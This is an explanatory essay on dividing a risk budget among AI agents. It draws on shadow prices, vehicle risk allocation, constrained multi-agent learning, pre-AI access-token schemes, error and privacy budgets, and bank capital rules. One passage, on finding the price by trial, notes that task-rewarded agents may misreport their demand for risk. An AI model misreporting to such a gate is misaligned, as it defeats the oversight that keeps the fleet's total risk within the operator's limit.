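Suppose the budget is 8 units of risk, and agents A, B and C have marginal values of 10 − r, 8 − r and 3 − r, where r is the amount of risk the agent takes. At a price of p per unit, an agent takes risk until its marginal value falls to p, so A takes 10 − p units and B takes 8 − p. If only A and B take risk, they take 18 − 2p units together, which equals the budget when p is 5. A then takes 5 units and B takes 3. C takes none, because its marginal value is never more than 3.

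An agent with a starting marginal value of *a* gains ar − r²/2 from *r* units, so A gains 37.5 and B gains 19.5, for a total of 57. Other ways of keeping to the same limit do worse:

| Method | A's risk | B's risk | C's risk | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 5 per unit | 5 | 3 | 0 | 57 |
| Equal quotas | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 45.3 |
| Unmetered permission for B only | 0 | 8 | 0 | 32 |
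| Unmetered permission for C only | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |

Equal quotas waste risk on C, which gains about 0.33 from its last unit when A would gain 7.33 from it. Unmetered permissions are even worse, because an agent that has one keeps taking risk until more is worth nothing to it. A alone would take 10 units, and B and C together would take 11, so an operator with a limit of 8 units can admit only B or only C.

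This comparison slightly understates what permissions can do, since an operator can attach a cap to each one. Caps of 5, 3 and 0 would also produce 57. But the operator would have to know the value of everyone's work to choose those caps, and would have to choose them again whenever the work changed.

The price also helps the operator decide how large the budget should be. With a ninth unit, the price falls to 4.5, A takes 5.5 units, B takes 3.5, and the total value rises by 4.75 to 61.75. That gain is slightly below the original price of 5 because each part of the extra unit is worth a bit less than the part before. When a business team asks for a bigger budget, the operator can compare the gain with the harm it expects from another unit of risk.

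The shadow price measures how scarce the budget is, not how much harm the risk does, so it differs from Pigou's tax. In *Agentic AI Systems Should Be Designed as Marginal Token Allocators*, Zhu applies the same mathematics to AI agents with separate limits on computing, delay and risk, and argues that the price of delay should fall to zero when there is time to spare. That makes sense for delay, but if the risk budget in the example were 21 units, the shadow price of risk would also be zero, and A would take its tenth unit for almost no benefit.

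An operator can avoid this by also charging for expected harm. Suppose each unit of risk causes expected harm worth 2. With a budget of 8, the agents pay 2 per unit for harm plus a shadow price of 3. The total is still 5 per unit, so they make the same choices as before. With a budget of 21, they pay only the 2 for harm and take 15 units of risk instead of 21.

### Finding the price by trial

Economists call the trial-and-error search for a price *tâtonnement*, French for "groping". An auctioneer, which could be part of the gate, announces a price, and each agent replies with the amount of risk it wants at that price. The auctioneer raises the price if the total exceeds the budget and lowers it if the total falls short. For instance, at a price of 3, A wants 7 units and B wants 5, so the auctioneer raises the price. At 6, they want 4 and 2, so the auctioneer lowers it.

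The simplest rule changes the price in proportion to the gap:

new price = old price + λ × (demand − budget)

With a step size of λ = 0.25 and a starting price of 3, the price goes to 4, then 4.5, then 4.75, halving its distance from the correct price of 5 each time. With λ = 1 and a starting price of 4, it alternates between 6 and 4 forever. The right step size depends on how strongly demand responds to the price, which the operator usually doesn't know in advance. A safer method is to find one price that is too low and one that is too high, try the midpoint, and keep halving the interval.

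The agents must wait for the price to settle before they act. If they acted at the opening price of 3, the fleet in this example would take 12 units. They must also report their demand honestly, but an agent rewarded only for its own task may have reason not to. The method requires very little communication, since the auctioneer sends out one number and each agent sends one back. An agent could also pass the same price on to any sub-agents it creates.

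### Risk allocation for vehicles

Ono and Williams, two MIT researchers, developed this idea for vehicles in two 2008 papers. *An Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* divides an allowed amount of risk among the parts of a single plan, and tests the method on choosing an underwater vehicle's depth. *Iterative Risk Allocation* then refines the method for vehicles that random disturbances push off course.

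Their limit is a chance constraint, which caps the probability of failure. If F₁, F₂ and so on are the ways a plan could fail, such as hitting a wall at a particular moment, the constraint is

Pr(F₁ or F₂ or …) ≤ Δ

The left-hand side is hard to calculate because the failures can overlap. But by Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of them happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. So the planner can divide Δ among the possible failures, giving each its own limit δᵢ. If each failure's probability stays within its limit, and the limits add up to no more than Δ, the plan as a whole is safe enough.

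The algorithm starts by dividing Δ equally and finding the best plan under those limits. The plan uses all the risk allowed in some places and less in others. The algorithm takes back part of the unused risk, divides it equally among the places where the plan is at its limit, and plans again. It repeats this until the plan stops improving, or until the plan reaches either every limit or none of them.

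On 237 random problems with an allowed failure probability of 5%, the resulting plans used an average control effort of 0.091, compared with 0.350 for an older, more cautious method. A method based on random sampling did about as well (0.096) but took 212 seconds per problem instead of a third of a second.

Working without prices is also this algorithm's weakness, because it checks whether an agent is at its limit but not how much the agent would gain from a larger quota. If the three agents above started with equal quotas, the algorithm would stop immediately, since all three would use their whole quota and leave no spare risk to move. The total would stay at 45.3.

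In *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems*, Ono and Williams (2010) added a price on risk so that several vehicles could share one chance constraint. Each vehicle calculates how much risk it would take at the announced price, and the auctioneer updates the price with Brent's method, a standard equation solver that combines interval-halving with faster guesses.

*Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement* (Ono and Williams, 2009) describes a simulated forest fire with a water tanker and a reconnaissance aircraft. Losing either aircraft would end the mission, and the allowed probability of that was 0.1%. Both work better when they fly low, where a crash is more likely, but the simulation penalized altitude 100 times as heavily for the tanker. The market gave the tanker 99.2% of the risk, and the total penalty came within 0.01% of what a central planner achieved.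 Because the weights were so unequal, the tanker was bound to get most of the risk, so the experiment is mainly a check that the method finds the right answer.

The speed results are more informative. With eight agents, the market took 37.5 seconds on average, central planning took 318.5, and the simple proportional rule took 797.8. The market took only 6.4 seconds with two agents, but it slowed as more were added because every round had to wait for the slowest agent. Today's computers are much faster, but a language-model agent may need several seconds to estimate how much risk to request. An operator would more plausibly post a price and update it every few minutes than hold an auction before each tool call.

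### Agents that learn under a shared limit

Ono and Williams's vehicles could calculate their demand because they had equations for their own motion. A reinforcement learning agent instead learns from rewards by trial and error, and researchers often have it learn the price in a similar way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation", which rises when costs exceed the budget and can fall when the agent is safely below it.

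Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, tested this on simulated buildings that shared an electricity grid. Each building's agent decided whether to draw power from the grid, use its battery or postpone demand, and average grid use had to stay below 27% of peak demand. The researchers trained the agents on many prices so that they could respond sensibly to whatever price they later faced. Each agent kept its own copy of the price, with no auctioneer to set it. The agent raised its copy when its own use exceeded an equal share of the limit, then averaged it with its neighbours' copies.

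The averaging was essential. Without it, the two agents with the highest demand pushed their own prices to the maximum, and the buildings stayed within the grid limit only by postponing demand indefinitely. The three-agent example helps explain why. If each agent adjusts a private price until its use matches an equal share, the agents end up with equal quotas, with A facing a price of 7.33 and C a price of 0.33. Averaging lets A's excess offset C's shortfall.

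With averaging, seven agents stayed within the limit in all ten test runs, at a cost only 0.086% higher than under a central price-setter with perfect information. The researchers also ran the method with up to 1,000 agents. When they instead trained agents on 414 pairs of prices fixed in advance, one for grid use and one for unmet demand, only 7 pairs kept grid use within the limit without letting postponed demand pile up.

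The unused energy in both systems suggests that the match with theory was looser than these results imply. The averaged price settled at 1.49 and the central price at 2.11, but both systems used about 44.9 kilowatt-hours against a limit of 47.1. A true shadow price can't be positive while part of the budget goes unused, so neither price was exactly right. An approximate price was good enough here because the buildings' behaviour changed only gradually with the price.

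### When actions come in lumps

Some agent actions, such as deleting a database, are all-or-nothing. Demand for risk then jumps at certain prices, and there may be no price at which it equals the budget. Ono and Williams's price search is guaranteed to succeed only if demand changes continuously with price, which they wrote it "typically" does. That assumption is reasonable for an aircraft's altitude but much less so for tool calls.

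The software fix, database deletion and early payment from the first section use 5, 5 and 4 units of risk and are worth $5,000, $3,000 and $1,000, respectively. A price could fill the original budget of 10 units exactly, but if the operator cuts the budget to 9, no single price selects the best combination. At a price between $600 and $1,000 per unit, only the fix is worthwhile, and it uses 5 units. Between $250 and $600, the fix and the deletion are both worthwhile, but together they need 10. The best choice is the fix and the payment, which use exactly 9 units and bring in $6,000, but any price low enough for the payment is also low enough for the deletion. Using a price alone, the operator can get at most $5,000 within the budget.

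The gate can recover the difference by offering the 4 leftover units to actions that still fit. Even without that step, the loss can't exceed the value of one action, the $3,000 deletion, which has the highest value per unit of those that didn't fit. Indivisibility therefore matters little when a fleet takes hundreds of small actions, but a great deal when one deployment uses half the budget.

Copies of one agent cause a similar jump because they all switch decisions at the same price, but this jump is easier to fix. The gate can set the price at the jump and admit agents at random until the budget is full. Random selection loses no value because the agents' actions are equally valuable.

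### When risks don't add

Adding up the separate failure probabilities usually overstates the total risk. In the 237 test problems, the actual failure rate averaged 3.8% when the limit was 5%, so about a quarter of the allowed risk went unused. Ono and Williams accepted this because the error is on the safe side. The sum never understates the risk, however the failures are related, provided that the separate probabilities are right. If ten agents each have a 1% chance of failing, the sum is 10%. The true chance of at least one failure is 9.6% if they fail independently, and 1% if a common trigger makes them all fail together.

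That last figure makes the risk look smaller than it is, because the 1% event is now ten failures at once. This didn't matter for the two aircraft, since losing one already ended the mission. But ten agents leaking customer records is worse than one, and a limit on the chance of *any* failure doesn't account for how many fail. An operator worried about common triggers needs a separate limit on how many agents can be exposed to the same trigger.

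Sometimes adding up charges understates the harm, as when five agents each delete one of five backups. The right charge for each deletion depends on what the other agents have done, so the Lagrangian no longer splits into one bracket per agent, and an agent that knows only its own task can't make the right choice. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues' method also requires that one agent's actions don't affect another's situation and that the agents' contributions to the limit simply add up. They acknowledge that this rules out robots working on the same object.

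*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) studied that case with three simulated robots pushing a package past obstacles. If the package hits something, it isn't obvious which robot to penalize. Penalizing all three equally can leave them deadlocked, because the robot that needs to steer and the two that need to keep pushing get the same signal. *SafeDiSTL* instead calculates how strongly each robot's action affected the violation and divides the penalty in those proportions.

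With one obstacle, the robots then delivered the package without a collision in 35.6% of trials. The rate was 7.0% under a standard method that charged for violations without dividing the blame this way, and 8.8% with no safety charge at all. With three obstacles, the new method's rate fell to 3.5%.

This approach would be hard to use for office agents. It needs a model of how each action changes the outcome, which exists for a package on a flat surface but not for a company's data. It also measures the size of each robot's influence but not its direction, so a robot pushing the package away from an obstacle could be charged as much as one pushing it towards the obstacle.

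### Late prices and average limits

A price that responds to past violations is always somewhat out of date. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) explains that a multiplier accumulates past violations, which makes costs swing around the budget instead of settling. Slower adjustment reduces the swings but lets violations last longer, while faster adjustment can make agents overcautious, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns. One remedy is to make the price also respond to the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing.

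*Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026) analyses a price that starts at zero and rises whenever agents use more than their steady allowance. Its setting is mobile-phone networks, where each base station has an energy budget, but the arithmetic applies to any agent that acts whenever its gain exceeds the current price. Suppose an agent gains 40 from each action and has a budget of 40 actions over 200 steps, which is a steady allowance of one action every five steps. Each action raises the price by 0.8, so the price needs 50 steps to reach 40. The agent uses up its budget in the first 40 steps, while the price is still too low to prevent any action.

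An agent that learns to anticipate the rising price can pace itself better. Jeong and colleagues substantially reduced the problem by rescaling the price to suit the value of the work. An operator could also start each day at the previous day's closing price instead of zero, but that price would be too low on the morning of an outage.

Price swings matter more for risk than for most resources, because a fleet can meet its limit on average and still break it badly. In the example where the price jumps between 4 and 6, agents that acted at each price would take 10 units one day and 6 the next, which averages to the budget of 8 but exceeds it every other day. Most constrained reinforcement learning limits only this kind of average. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a cost limit of 25 that incurs no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and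 a cost of 100 in the other ten. The agent meets the limit because its average cost is 10.

They then tested five standard methods on simulated navigation tasks, where the worst tenth of runs had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of the agents also broke the limit on average, but one method averaged 19 against a limit of 25 and still averaged 139 in its worst tenth of runs. On one task the researchers tried 16 stricter settings, some of which let the agent observe its remaining budget. The agents largely stopped doing the task before their worst runs came within the limit. On simulated running robots, several methods kept even the worst runs within the limit while the robots still ran well. A higher price seems to work when safe ways of doing the task are easy to find, and otherwise to mostly stop agents from doing it.

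A hard stop is more reliable than a price. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a system that only charged for unsafe actions had violation rates of 7.95% on a simulated pendulum and 35.4% on a simulated drone. A system that overrode those actions had none, by construction. Neither of Jeong and colleagues' pricing methods could guarantee that every run stayed within budget, so they blocked any action the remaining budget couldn't cover and used the price to spread out the spending. A gate can do the same with a risk budget, as long as it deducts each charge before the action runs. The price then affects how much useful work the fleet gets done before it reaches the limit, and an error in the price can waste some of the budget but can't make the fleet exceed it.

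## What happened when organisations priced access and risk before AI agents?

Between 2004 and 2013, several groups of researchers worked out how an organisation could charge its employees for access to sensitive information. They faced many of the same questions as a risk budget for AI agents, such as what to charge for and what to do when someone's budget runs out. Their papers describe proposals, simulations and a prototype rather than everyday use. Budgets for other kinds of harm have been used in practice. BP ran one for greenhouse gases, Google has one for service failures, and statisticians use one for privacy.

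### Tokens for reading secrets

The 2004 proposal to build risk into access decisions came from JASON, an independent group of scientists that had reviewed the Pentagon's classification system. JASON found that the secrecy rules dated from the 1940s and that security clearance took so long that many soldiers could never get it in practice (Washington Times, 2004). People therefore worked around the rules by giving documents too low a classification so that they could carry them between meetings. The military also left images from its Predator drones unclassified and relied on improvised practices to protect them.

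JASON wanted to charge for each transaction instead of giving each document a fixed label. Reading a secret on a secure screen is less risky than taking away a printed copy, but the same clearance covered both. JASON's unit was a token, which Parkinson and colleagues describe as the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on screen for one day. In *Trading in Risk*, Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007) explain that the charge would be the chance of a leak multiplied by the damage it would do. If a printed copy were ten times as likely to leak as a screen view, and the document were twice as damaging as a typical one, the copy would cost 20 tokens. The government would limit the total expected damage by limiting the number of tokens it issued.

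JASON proposed that managers pass tokens down the hierarchy, perhaps once a year, and that employees who ran out ask for more. It didn't give a mathematical way to calculate the risk, and the scheme remained a proposal.

J. William Leonard, who ran the office that oversaw government secrecy, broadly agreed with the criticism but thought the problem differed between the battlefield and Washington. He noted that the national rules only set out what agencies *could* classify, and that each agency wrote its own guidance from them. Some of the rigidity may therefore have come from the agencies, in which case it would have carried over to a new pricing system.

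### A graded zone between yes and no

*Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007) supplied the missing calculation of the risk of a leak. Conventional clearance rules let people read a document only if their clearance is at least as high as its sensitivity and they belong to all of its categories, such as a particular project. These rules in effect treat a leak as impossible when the reader passes both tests and certain otherwise. Cheng and colleagues replaced these two extremes with a probability that rises gradually.

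One part of that probability covers readers who give in to temptation. If *c* is the reader's clearance level and *s* is the document's sensitivity level, the temptation index is

T = a^(s − c) / (m − s)

where *a* is how many times more damaging each level is than the one below, and *m* is a level so sensitive that no computer should decide who gets access. An S-shaped curve then turns the index into a probability:

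P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − t)))

Here *t* is the index at which a leak becomes as likely as not, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. With the example settings in the paper (a = 10, m = 11, k = 1 and t = 3), a reader with level-5 clearance would present these risks:

| Document's level | Temptation index | Probability of a leak | Damage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 5.6% | 100,000 | 5,600 |
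| 6 | 2 | 26.9% | 1,000,000 | 269,000 |
| 7 | 25 | almost 100% | 10,000,000 | almost 10,000,000 |

A separate calculation covers slips of the tongue, which matter more when the reader has little need for the information.

The organisation sets two boundaries on this scale. Access is free below the soft boundary, and the system refuses it above the hard boundary. In between, employees pay the difference between the risk and the soft boundary out of a personal line of credit. If the soft boundary were 6,000 and the hard boundary 500,000, the level-6 document would cost 263,000 units and the system would refuse access to the level-7 document. The organisation would periodically compare each employee's results with the risk they had used, reward those with the best return, and adjust their credit. A security officer could move the boundaries during a crisis.

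The probabilities in the example are clearly too high. Even the most trusted reader has a 4.7% chance of leaking the least sensitive document, a rate no intelligence agency could survive. Cheng and colleagues required only that riskier accesses get higher numbers. Such numbers can steer people towards safer choices, but an organisation can't use them to work out how much damage its total budget allows.

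They also built a prototype into System S, an experimental IBM system for analysing large streams of data. Users asked a question and stated the most risk they would spend on it. The software proposed several ways of answering, each with its own risk, and deducted the risk of the chosen one from the user's budget. A hedge fund manager, for instance, could get detailed information about one company without permanent access to such information about every company. The prototype showed that a computer could calculate and enforce the charges, but not how people would respond to them. The researchers also left open how to divide the organisation's total risk budget among its employees.

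### Buying risk from a colleague

Economists and computer scientists had tried using markets to solve related problems. In 2000, Yechiam Yemini and colleagues described *MarketNet*, in which the owners of computer resources limited attackers' power by setting prices and giving clients budgets. Each part of the network had to earn its budget by sharing its own resources. That requirement makes little sense for a clerk who needs to read a file.

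Molloy and colleagues designed a market in which employees would trade risk tokens for an internal currency. Security officers would issue the tokens up to the organisation's limit, and employees would trade them in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post prices, as on a stock exchange. If access cost too much, the employee could ask for a safer form of it, such as a screen view instead of a printout.

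The designers expected objections. An auditor could no longer ask whether a particular person was allowed to read a particular file, because the answer was yes for anyone who could afford it. Employees might hoard tokens to block their colleagues, and a spy could buy tokens with help from outside. Most of the proposed defences relied on pay. One version was

pay = base salary + α × profit − κ × (profit − forecast)²

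where profit is the benefit from the employee's access plus net income from trading, and α and κ are positive numbers. The last term penalizes inaccurate forecasts. A spy who forecast a large benefit, bought many tokens and produced nothing useful would lose pay and attract an audit. The system could also charge more to anyone who was stockpiling tokens.

All of this works only if the organisation can measure the benefit of reading a document. That may be possible for a trader, whose quarterly results can be compared, but it is hard for an intelligence analyst whose reading rules out a false lead. The formula could also discourage employees from pursuing uncertain but promising work, because it penalises a surprisingly good result as much as a surprisingly bad one.

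The researchers then simulated the market. An idealised auction used 98–99% of the risk budget, and the ordinary double auction used around 92–95%. When management divided the tokens in advance, employees used only about 15%, largely because of how the simulation was designed. Each simulated employee had to request documents in a fixed order, so one who had too few tokens for the next document left the rest unused. Real employees could have chosen a document that required fewer tokens. The comparison also leaves out simple remedies, such as a manager moving unused tokens once a week.

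In the simulation, conventional clearances produced more benefit than the market but far more harm, and were more likely to end in a net loss. A hard boundary reduced the worst losses but didn't prevent all losses, which supports combining a budget with a ceiling. The researchers had no real data on leaks, so they drew the benefits and damages from assumed distributions. They also assumed that the pay incentives would keep traders honest, so the simulation didn't test the defences against spies and hoarders.

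Intel plant managers and sales staff took part in experiments that allocated chip-making capacity through an internal market. Molloy and colleagues report that the participants' efficiency rose from 86.6% to 99% by the third round. The risk of a leak is harder to trade than chip-making capacity, though, because nobody can count leaks that haven't happened.

### Charging for ordinary work

In 2010, Debin Liu and colleagues proposed budget-based access control, which gave employees a periodic risk budget instead of using a market. Each exceptional access used up part of the budget, and the amount was larger for riskier accesses and riskier employees. The organisation rewarded employees who finished their work with budget left and punished those who ran out first. *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives*, a related 2009 paper by members of the same group, reported experiments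 in which a risk budget made people take fewer unnecessary risks. This result is encouraging, although people in an experiment don't have careers or patients at stake.

Salim, Reid and colleagues objected in *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (2013) that charging only for exceptional access ignores employees who misuse the permissions they already have. They also criticised *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* for giving the largest budgets to people with the highest clearances, who could do the most damage if they turned against the organisation.

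Their own scheme was for places such as hospitals, where refusing access can be as dangerous as allowing it. They cite a study of eight Norwegian hospitals where about 74% of staff could override a refusal when they judged it necessary. Overrides accounted for 17% of all accesses to records, and in one month staff used them to open 54% of the active records. There were too many overrides for anyone to check which ones were improper.

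Under the new scheme, all access has a price. People whose role already includes a permission pay the base price, and others pay a multiple of it. A nurse with a budget of 200 units might pay 2 units to open a record on her own ward and 10 for one elsewhere, so she could open 100 records on her own ward or 20 elsewhere. Using a more powerful role than necessary also costs more. The organisation sets an infinite multiple where it wants a strict prohibition, for example to stop one person from both requesting and approving a payment.

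The base price reflects the worst thing a malicious user could do with the permission, whereas the earlier schemes charged for expected damage. This avoids guessing how likely each employee is to misbehave, but it charges as much for rare disasters as for common ones of the same size. Someone must still estimate the worst outcome, which Salim and colleagues suggest doing by adding up costs such as restoring lost data and paying legal claims.

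Budgets expire at the end of each round, and running out early marks an employee for audit. The budget is also supposed to stop anyone from copying thousands of records, which conflicts with the rule that nothing must interfere with care. If the system blocks a nurse whose budget runs out during a busy night, it may harm a patient. If it only reports her to an auditor, a thief can keep copying until the auditor responds. The hospital could let her continue at a slower rate, but it would still have to choose how much theft to tolerate so that staff can get records in an emergency.

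### Obstacles for people and for software

The designers of these schemes identified several obstacles, which Parkinson and colleagues review with software users in mind. One is that people would tire of considering a price before each access. JASON wanted to distribute tokens with as little disruption as possible, and the designers of the hospital scheme worried about burdening users. An AI agent can read a price before every tool call without getting tired, but to choose well it also needs to know what the action is worth. A doctor usually knows why a record matters, while an agent may have only a brief instruction to go on.

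Another barrier was assigning a cost to every task, and replacing people with software only partly removes it. Agents act through a defined list of tools, which is easier to price than everything a nurse might do. Platforms also already sort many operations into categories. GitHub, for example, orders its roles from Read to Admin. Such categories can justify charging more for changing a file than for reading it, but they don't establish how much more.

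Expiring budgets created a different problem. Employees who expect to lose their remaining budget on Friday have a reason to spend it on Thursday, even on something unimportant. Parkinson and colleagues suggest refilling an agent's budget continuously. This would prevent the end-of-period rush, but because their proposed budget has a maximum, an agent with a full budget would still have a reason to spend, since any further refill is lost. A low maximum would keep the waste small but might leave the agent without enough for an unusually large task.

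Most of the schemes also depended on people wanting bonuses or fearing audits, and software has neither motive unless its designers give it an equivalent.

### BP, Google and private statistics

Molloy and colleagues cite the oil company BP's internal emissions market as a precedent for their own market. In 1998 BP announced that by 2010 it would cut its greenhouse-gas emissions to 10% below their 1990 level. In 2000 it gave its business units emission allowances and let them trade. BP reached its target in 2001 and ended the internal trading, as governments were starting their own emissions markets.

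The price may explain little of BP's reductions. David Victor and Joshua House interviewed BP managers for a study published in 2006 and found that no money changed hands. The scheme mainly made managers aware of reductions that would save money anyway. BP also let the market operate only until the cost exceeded what the company would tolerate, much like a hybrid scheme with a maximum price. BP's experience therefore shows that business units can measure and trade a shared harm, but not that they would obey a strict limit once doing so became expensive.

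Google's engineers set a reliability target for each service and treat the permitted failures as an "error budget". If a service must answer 99.9% of requests successfully and receives a billion requests in three months, it can fail a million times. A faulty release that causes 250,000 failures uses a quarter of that budget. When the budget runs out, the team stops routine releases and works on reliability, although it can still make urgent fixes.

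Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) explains that error budgets settled a recurring dispute. Developers wanted to release new features quickly, while the engineers who kept services running wanted fewer changes, because changes caused about 70% of outages. An error budget gives developers a reason to test risky releases, since a failure could delay their next release. Product managers choose the reliability target and monitoring software counts the failures, so neither group has to accept the other's estimate of the risk.

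The budget counts harm only after it happens. One bad release can use several times the remaining budget before anyone stops it, which is acceptable for a brief outage but not for a deleted database. Failures caused by a broken network also count, so developers may have to delay releases because of a problem they didn't cause. Google also used up spare budget deliberately. When Chubby, an internal service that many others relied on, had been more reliable than its target, engineers switched it off for a while to reveal which systems depended on it too heavily.

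Error budgets have lasted, and many other companies have copied them. The evidence that they improve reliability comes mostly from engineers' own accounts rather than controlled comparisons. But a company can adopt them without inventing a currency or estimating the probability of an event it has never seen.

**Privacy budgets.** Publishing many statistics about the same people can gradually reveal facts about individuals, even if each statistic looks harmless. Differential privacy, introduced in 2006, limits this by adding random noise to the results. For two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one person's data, and any set of possible results S, an analysis M must satisfy

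Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

A small ε means that one person's data can barely change the result. In the simplest accounting method, the ε values of separate analyses add up, so ten analyses with an ε of 0.1 each use a total of 1. An organisation can set a limit on the total and refuse any analysis that would exceed it.

PrivateKube, which Tao Luo and colleagues presented in *Privacy Budget Scheduling* (2021), shares such a budget among teams training machine-learning models. It divides data into blocks, for example by day, and gives each block its own budget. Unlike computing power, which becomes available again when a job finishes, a privacy budget can't be reused, so PrivateKube releases it gradually and favours requests that need a small share of it. Suppose a block has a budget of 1, and a request for 0.8 arrives before five requests for 0.2 each. Serving them in order would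 complete two jobs, while favouring the small ones would complete five. In tests on Amazon reviews, PrivateKube trained more models than simpler methods under the same privacy limit.

A successor called DPack treats the choice as a packing problem, similar to fitting indivisible actions into a risk budget. On a workload based on records from Alibaba's computing clusters, it completed 1.3 to 1.7 times as many tasks as PrivateKube's fairness-based method, but was somewhat less fair. Both are research systems that ration the budget without charging for it.

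Organisations have also used privacy budgets in practice, but with limits less strict than the mathematics. The US Census Bureau raised the privacy budget for its 2020 redistricting data from about 12 in an April 2021 trial version to about 20 in the final one, after users asked for more accurate figures. Apple gave users' devices a new privacy budget every day. Jun Tang and colleagues calculated in 2017 that this could allow a privacy loss of up to 16 per day, which kept adding up for as long as a user took part. Renewing an error budget each quarter makes sense because an outage ends when the service recovers, but a privacy leak is permanent. An operator that renews a risk budget for irreversible actions likewise accepts further permanent losses in each period.

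### Counting what has been used

Google's error budgets suggest that a workable scheme needs a measurable unit and a limit that stops some activity once it is reached. BP had a measurable unit, but its limit was flexible. Emissions fell anyway because many reductions saved money. Privacy budgets show that the unit doesn't have to be observable, because mathematicians can prove an upper limit on privacy loss before the analysis runs.

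The schemes for secrets had neither a count nor a proof. Leaks are rare and often go undetected. Salim and colleagues cite a Verizon report in which organisations took weeks or longer to discover more than 70% of data breaches. An organisation with so little feedback would struggle to correct its prices. Molloy and colleagues argue that limiting the number of tokens limits the damage even when the risk estimates are inaccurate. But if the true risk is ten times the estimate, the same number of tokens allows ten times the expected damage.

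Measurement may be only part of the explanation. Error budgets also helped two groups that had to work together, while access tokens would have given most employees extra work, mainly for the organisation's benefit. With so few cases, it is hard to tell how much each factor mattered.

For AI agents, the answer probably differs by action. An operator soon learns how many deployments failed, so it can use that experience to correct what it charges for them. It also knows before a payment that the money at stake can't exceed the amount paid, however unreliable the agent is. A confidential file is more like JASON's documents, because the operator may never find out that it leaked. Payments and deployments are therefore better places to start using a risk budget than access to secrets, although the idea began with secrets.

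## What can bank capital rules teach about dividing a risk budget?

Banks must hold capital against losses from problems such as botched payments and failed software releases. A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put in or left in the business, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Because capital is limited and expensive, a bank has to divide it among its business units, much as an operator would divide a risk budget among agents. Banks have good mathematical methods for dividing the total, but they have been much worse at measuring the risk.

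### Losses from mistakes, fraud and broken systems

The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, part of the international standards written by central banks and bank supervisors, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from failed processes, people and systems, or from outside events. Its examples include data-entry errors, hacking, giving someone unapproved access to a client's account, and "model / system misoperation", all of which an agent could cause.

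Operational risk also resembles agent risk in that it is a by-product of useful work. A bank can earn more interest by lending to riskier borrowers, but it earns nothing extra by making more data-entry errors. It can reduce those errors by doing less work or by doing it more carefully.

The comparison works best for financial losses. The Basel definition of operational risk includes fines and legal settlements but excludes damage to the bank's reputation, and capital can't undo a leak of medical records.

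### Measuring the worst days

Banks mostly use two measures of how bad losses could get. Value at risk at the 95% level is the amount that losses exceed no more than 5% of the time. Expected shortfall at the same level is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

Suppose a payments agent has a 4% chance each month of making a mistake that costs $100,000, and otherwise costs nothing. Its value at risk is zero, because the mistake happens less than 5% of the time. Its expected shortfall is $80,000, because four-fifths of the worst 5% of months cost $100,000 and the rest cost nothing. Now add an identical agent that makes mistakes independently:

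| Measure at the 95% level | One agent | Sum of two separate figures | Two agents measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Expected shortfall | $80,000 | $160,000 | $103,200 |

The chance that at least one agent makes a mistake is 7.84%, so the pair's value at risk is $100,000. An operator that measured each agent separately and added the results would set aside nothing. Value at risk also does not measure the size of losses beyond its threshold. If the mistake cost $100 million, one agent's value at risk would still be zero, while its expected shortfall would be $80 million.

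Mathematicians call a risk measure coherent if it meets four conditions:

- The risk of a combination is never more than the sum of the separate risks, a property called sub-additivity.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- A position whose losses are at least as large in every case has at least as much risk.
- A certain extra loss of $1 adds $1 to the risk.

Expected shortfall meets all four, while value at risk fails on sub-additivity. With a sub-additive measure, the fleet stays within the total budget if every agent stays within its share. Value at risk doesn't guarantee this, and the fleet can end up far over the total.

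In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) proposes a charge for each agent action and warns that expected shortfall can give inconsistent answers when it is recalculated at each step in a series of decisions. It may rate one plan safer than another today even though it will rate the other safer tomorrow, whatever happens in between.

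### Splitting the total between agents

Suppose agents A and B have losses with standard deviations of 3 and 4, where the standard deviation measures how widely losses vary around their average. For simplicity, the operator holds capital equal to one standard deviation of the fleet's total losses. If *c* is the correlation between the two agents' losses, the total is

√(3² + 4² + 2 × *c* × 3 × 4)

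If their losses are uncorrelated, the agents need 5 units of capital together, compared with 7 separately, because they rarely have large losses at the same time. The operator has to decide how to divide the saving of 2 units among them.

One approach charges each agent for the capital the operator would save by removing it. The fleet needs 5 units of capital with both agents, 4 without A and 3 without B, so the operator charges A 1 unit and B 2. These charges cover only 3 of the 5 units. The operator could scale them up to cover all 5, but Tasche (2007) points out in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* that the scaled charges don't reliably show which business unit to expand.

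Euler allocation instead charges each agent according to how fast the total would rise if that agent did slightly more of the same work. For standard deviations, the formula is

agent's share = covariance of the agent's losses with the fleet's losses ÷ standard deviation of the fleet's losses

With no correlation, A's share is 9/5 = 1.8 and B's is 16/5 = 3.2. A theorem by Leonhard Euler guarantees that the shares add up to the total for any smooth risk measure that doubles when all activity doubles. If the measure is also sub-additive, no agent's share exceeds what it would need on its own.

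| Correlation | Total | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.08 | 2.47 | 3.62 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

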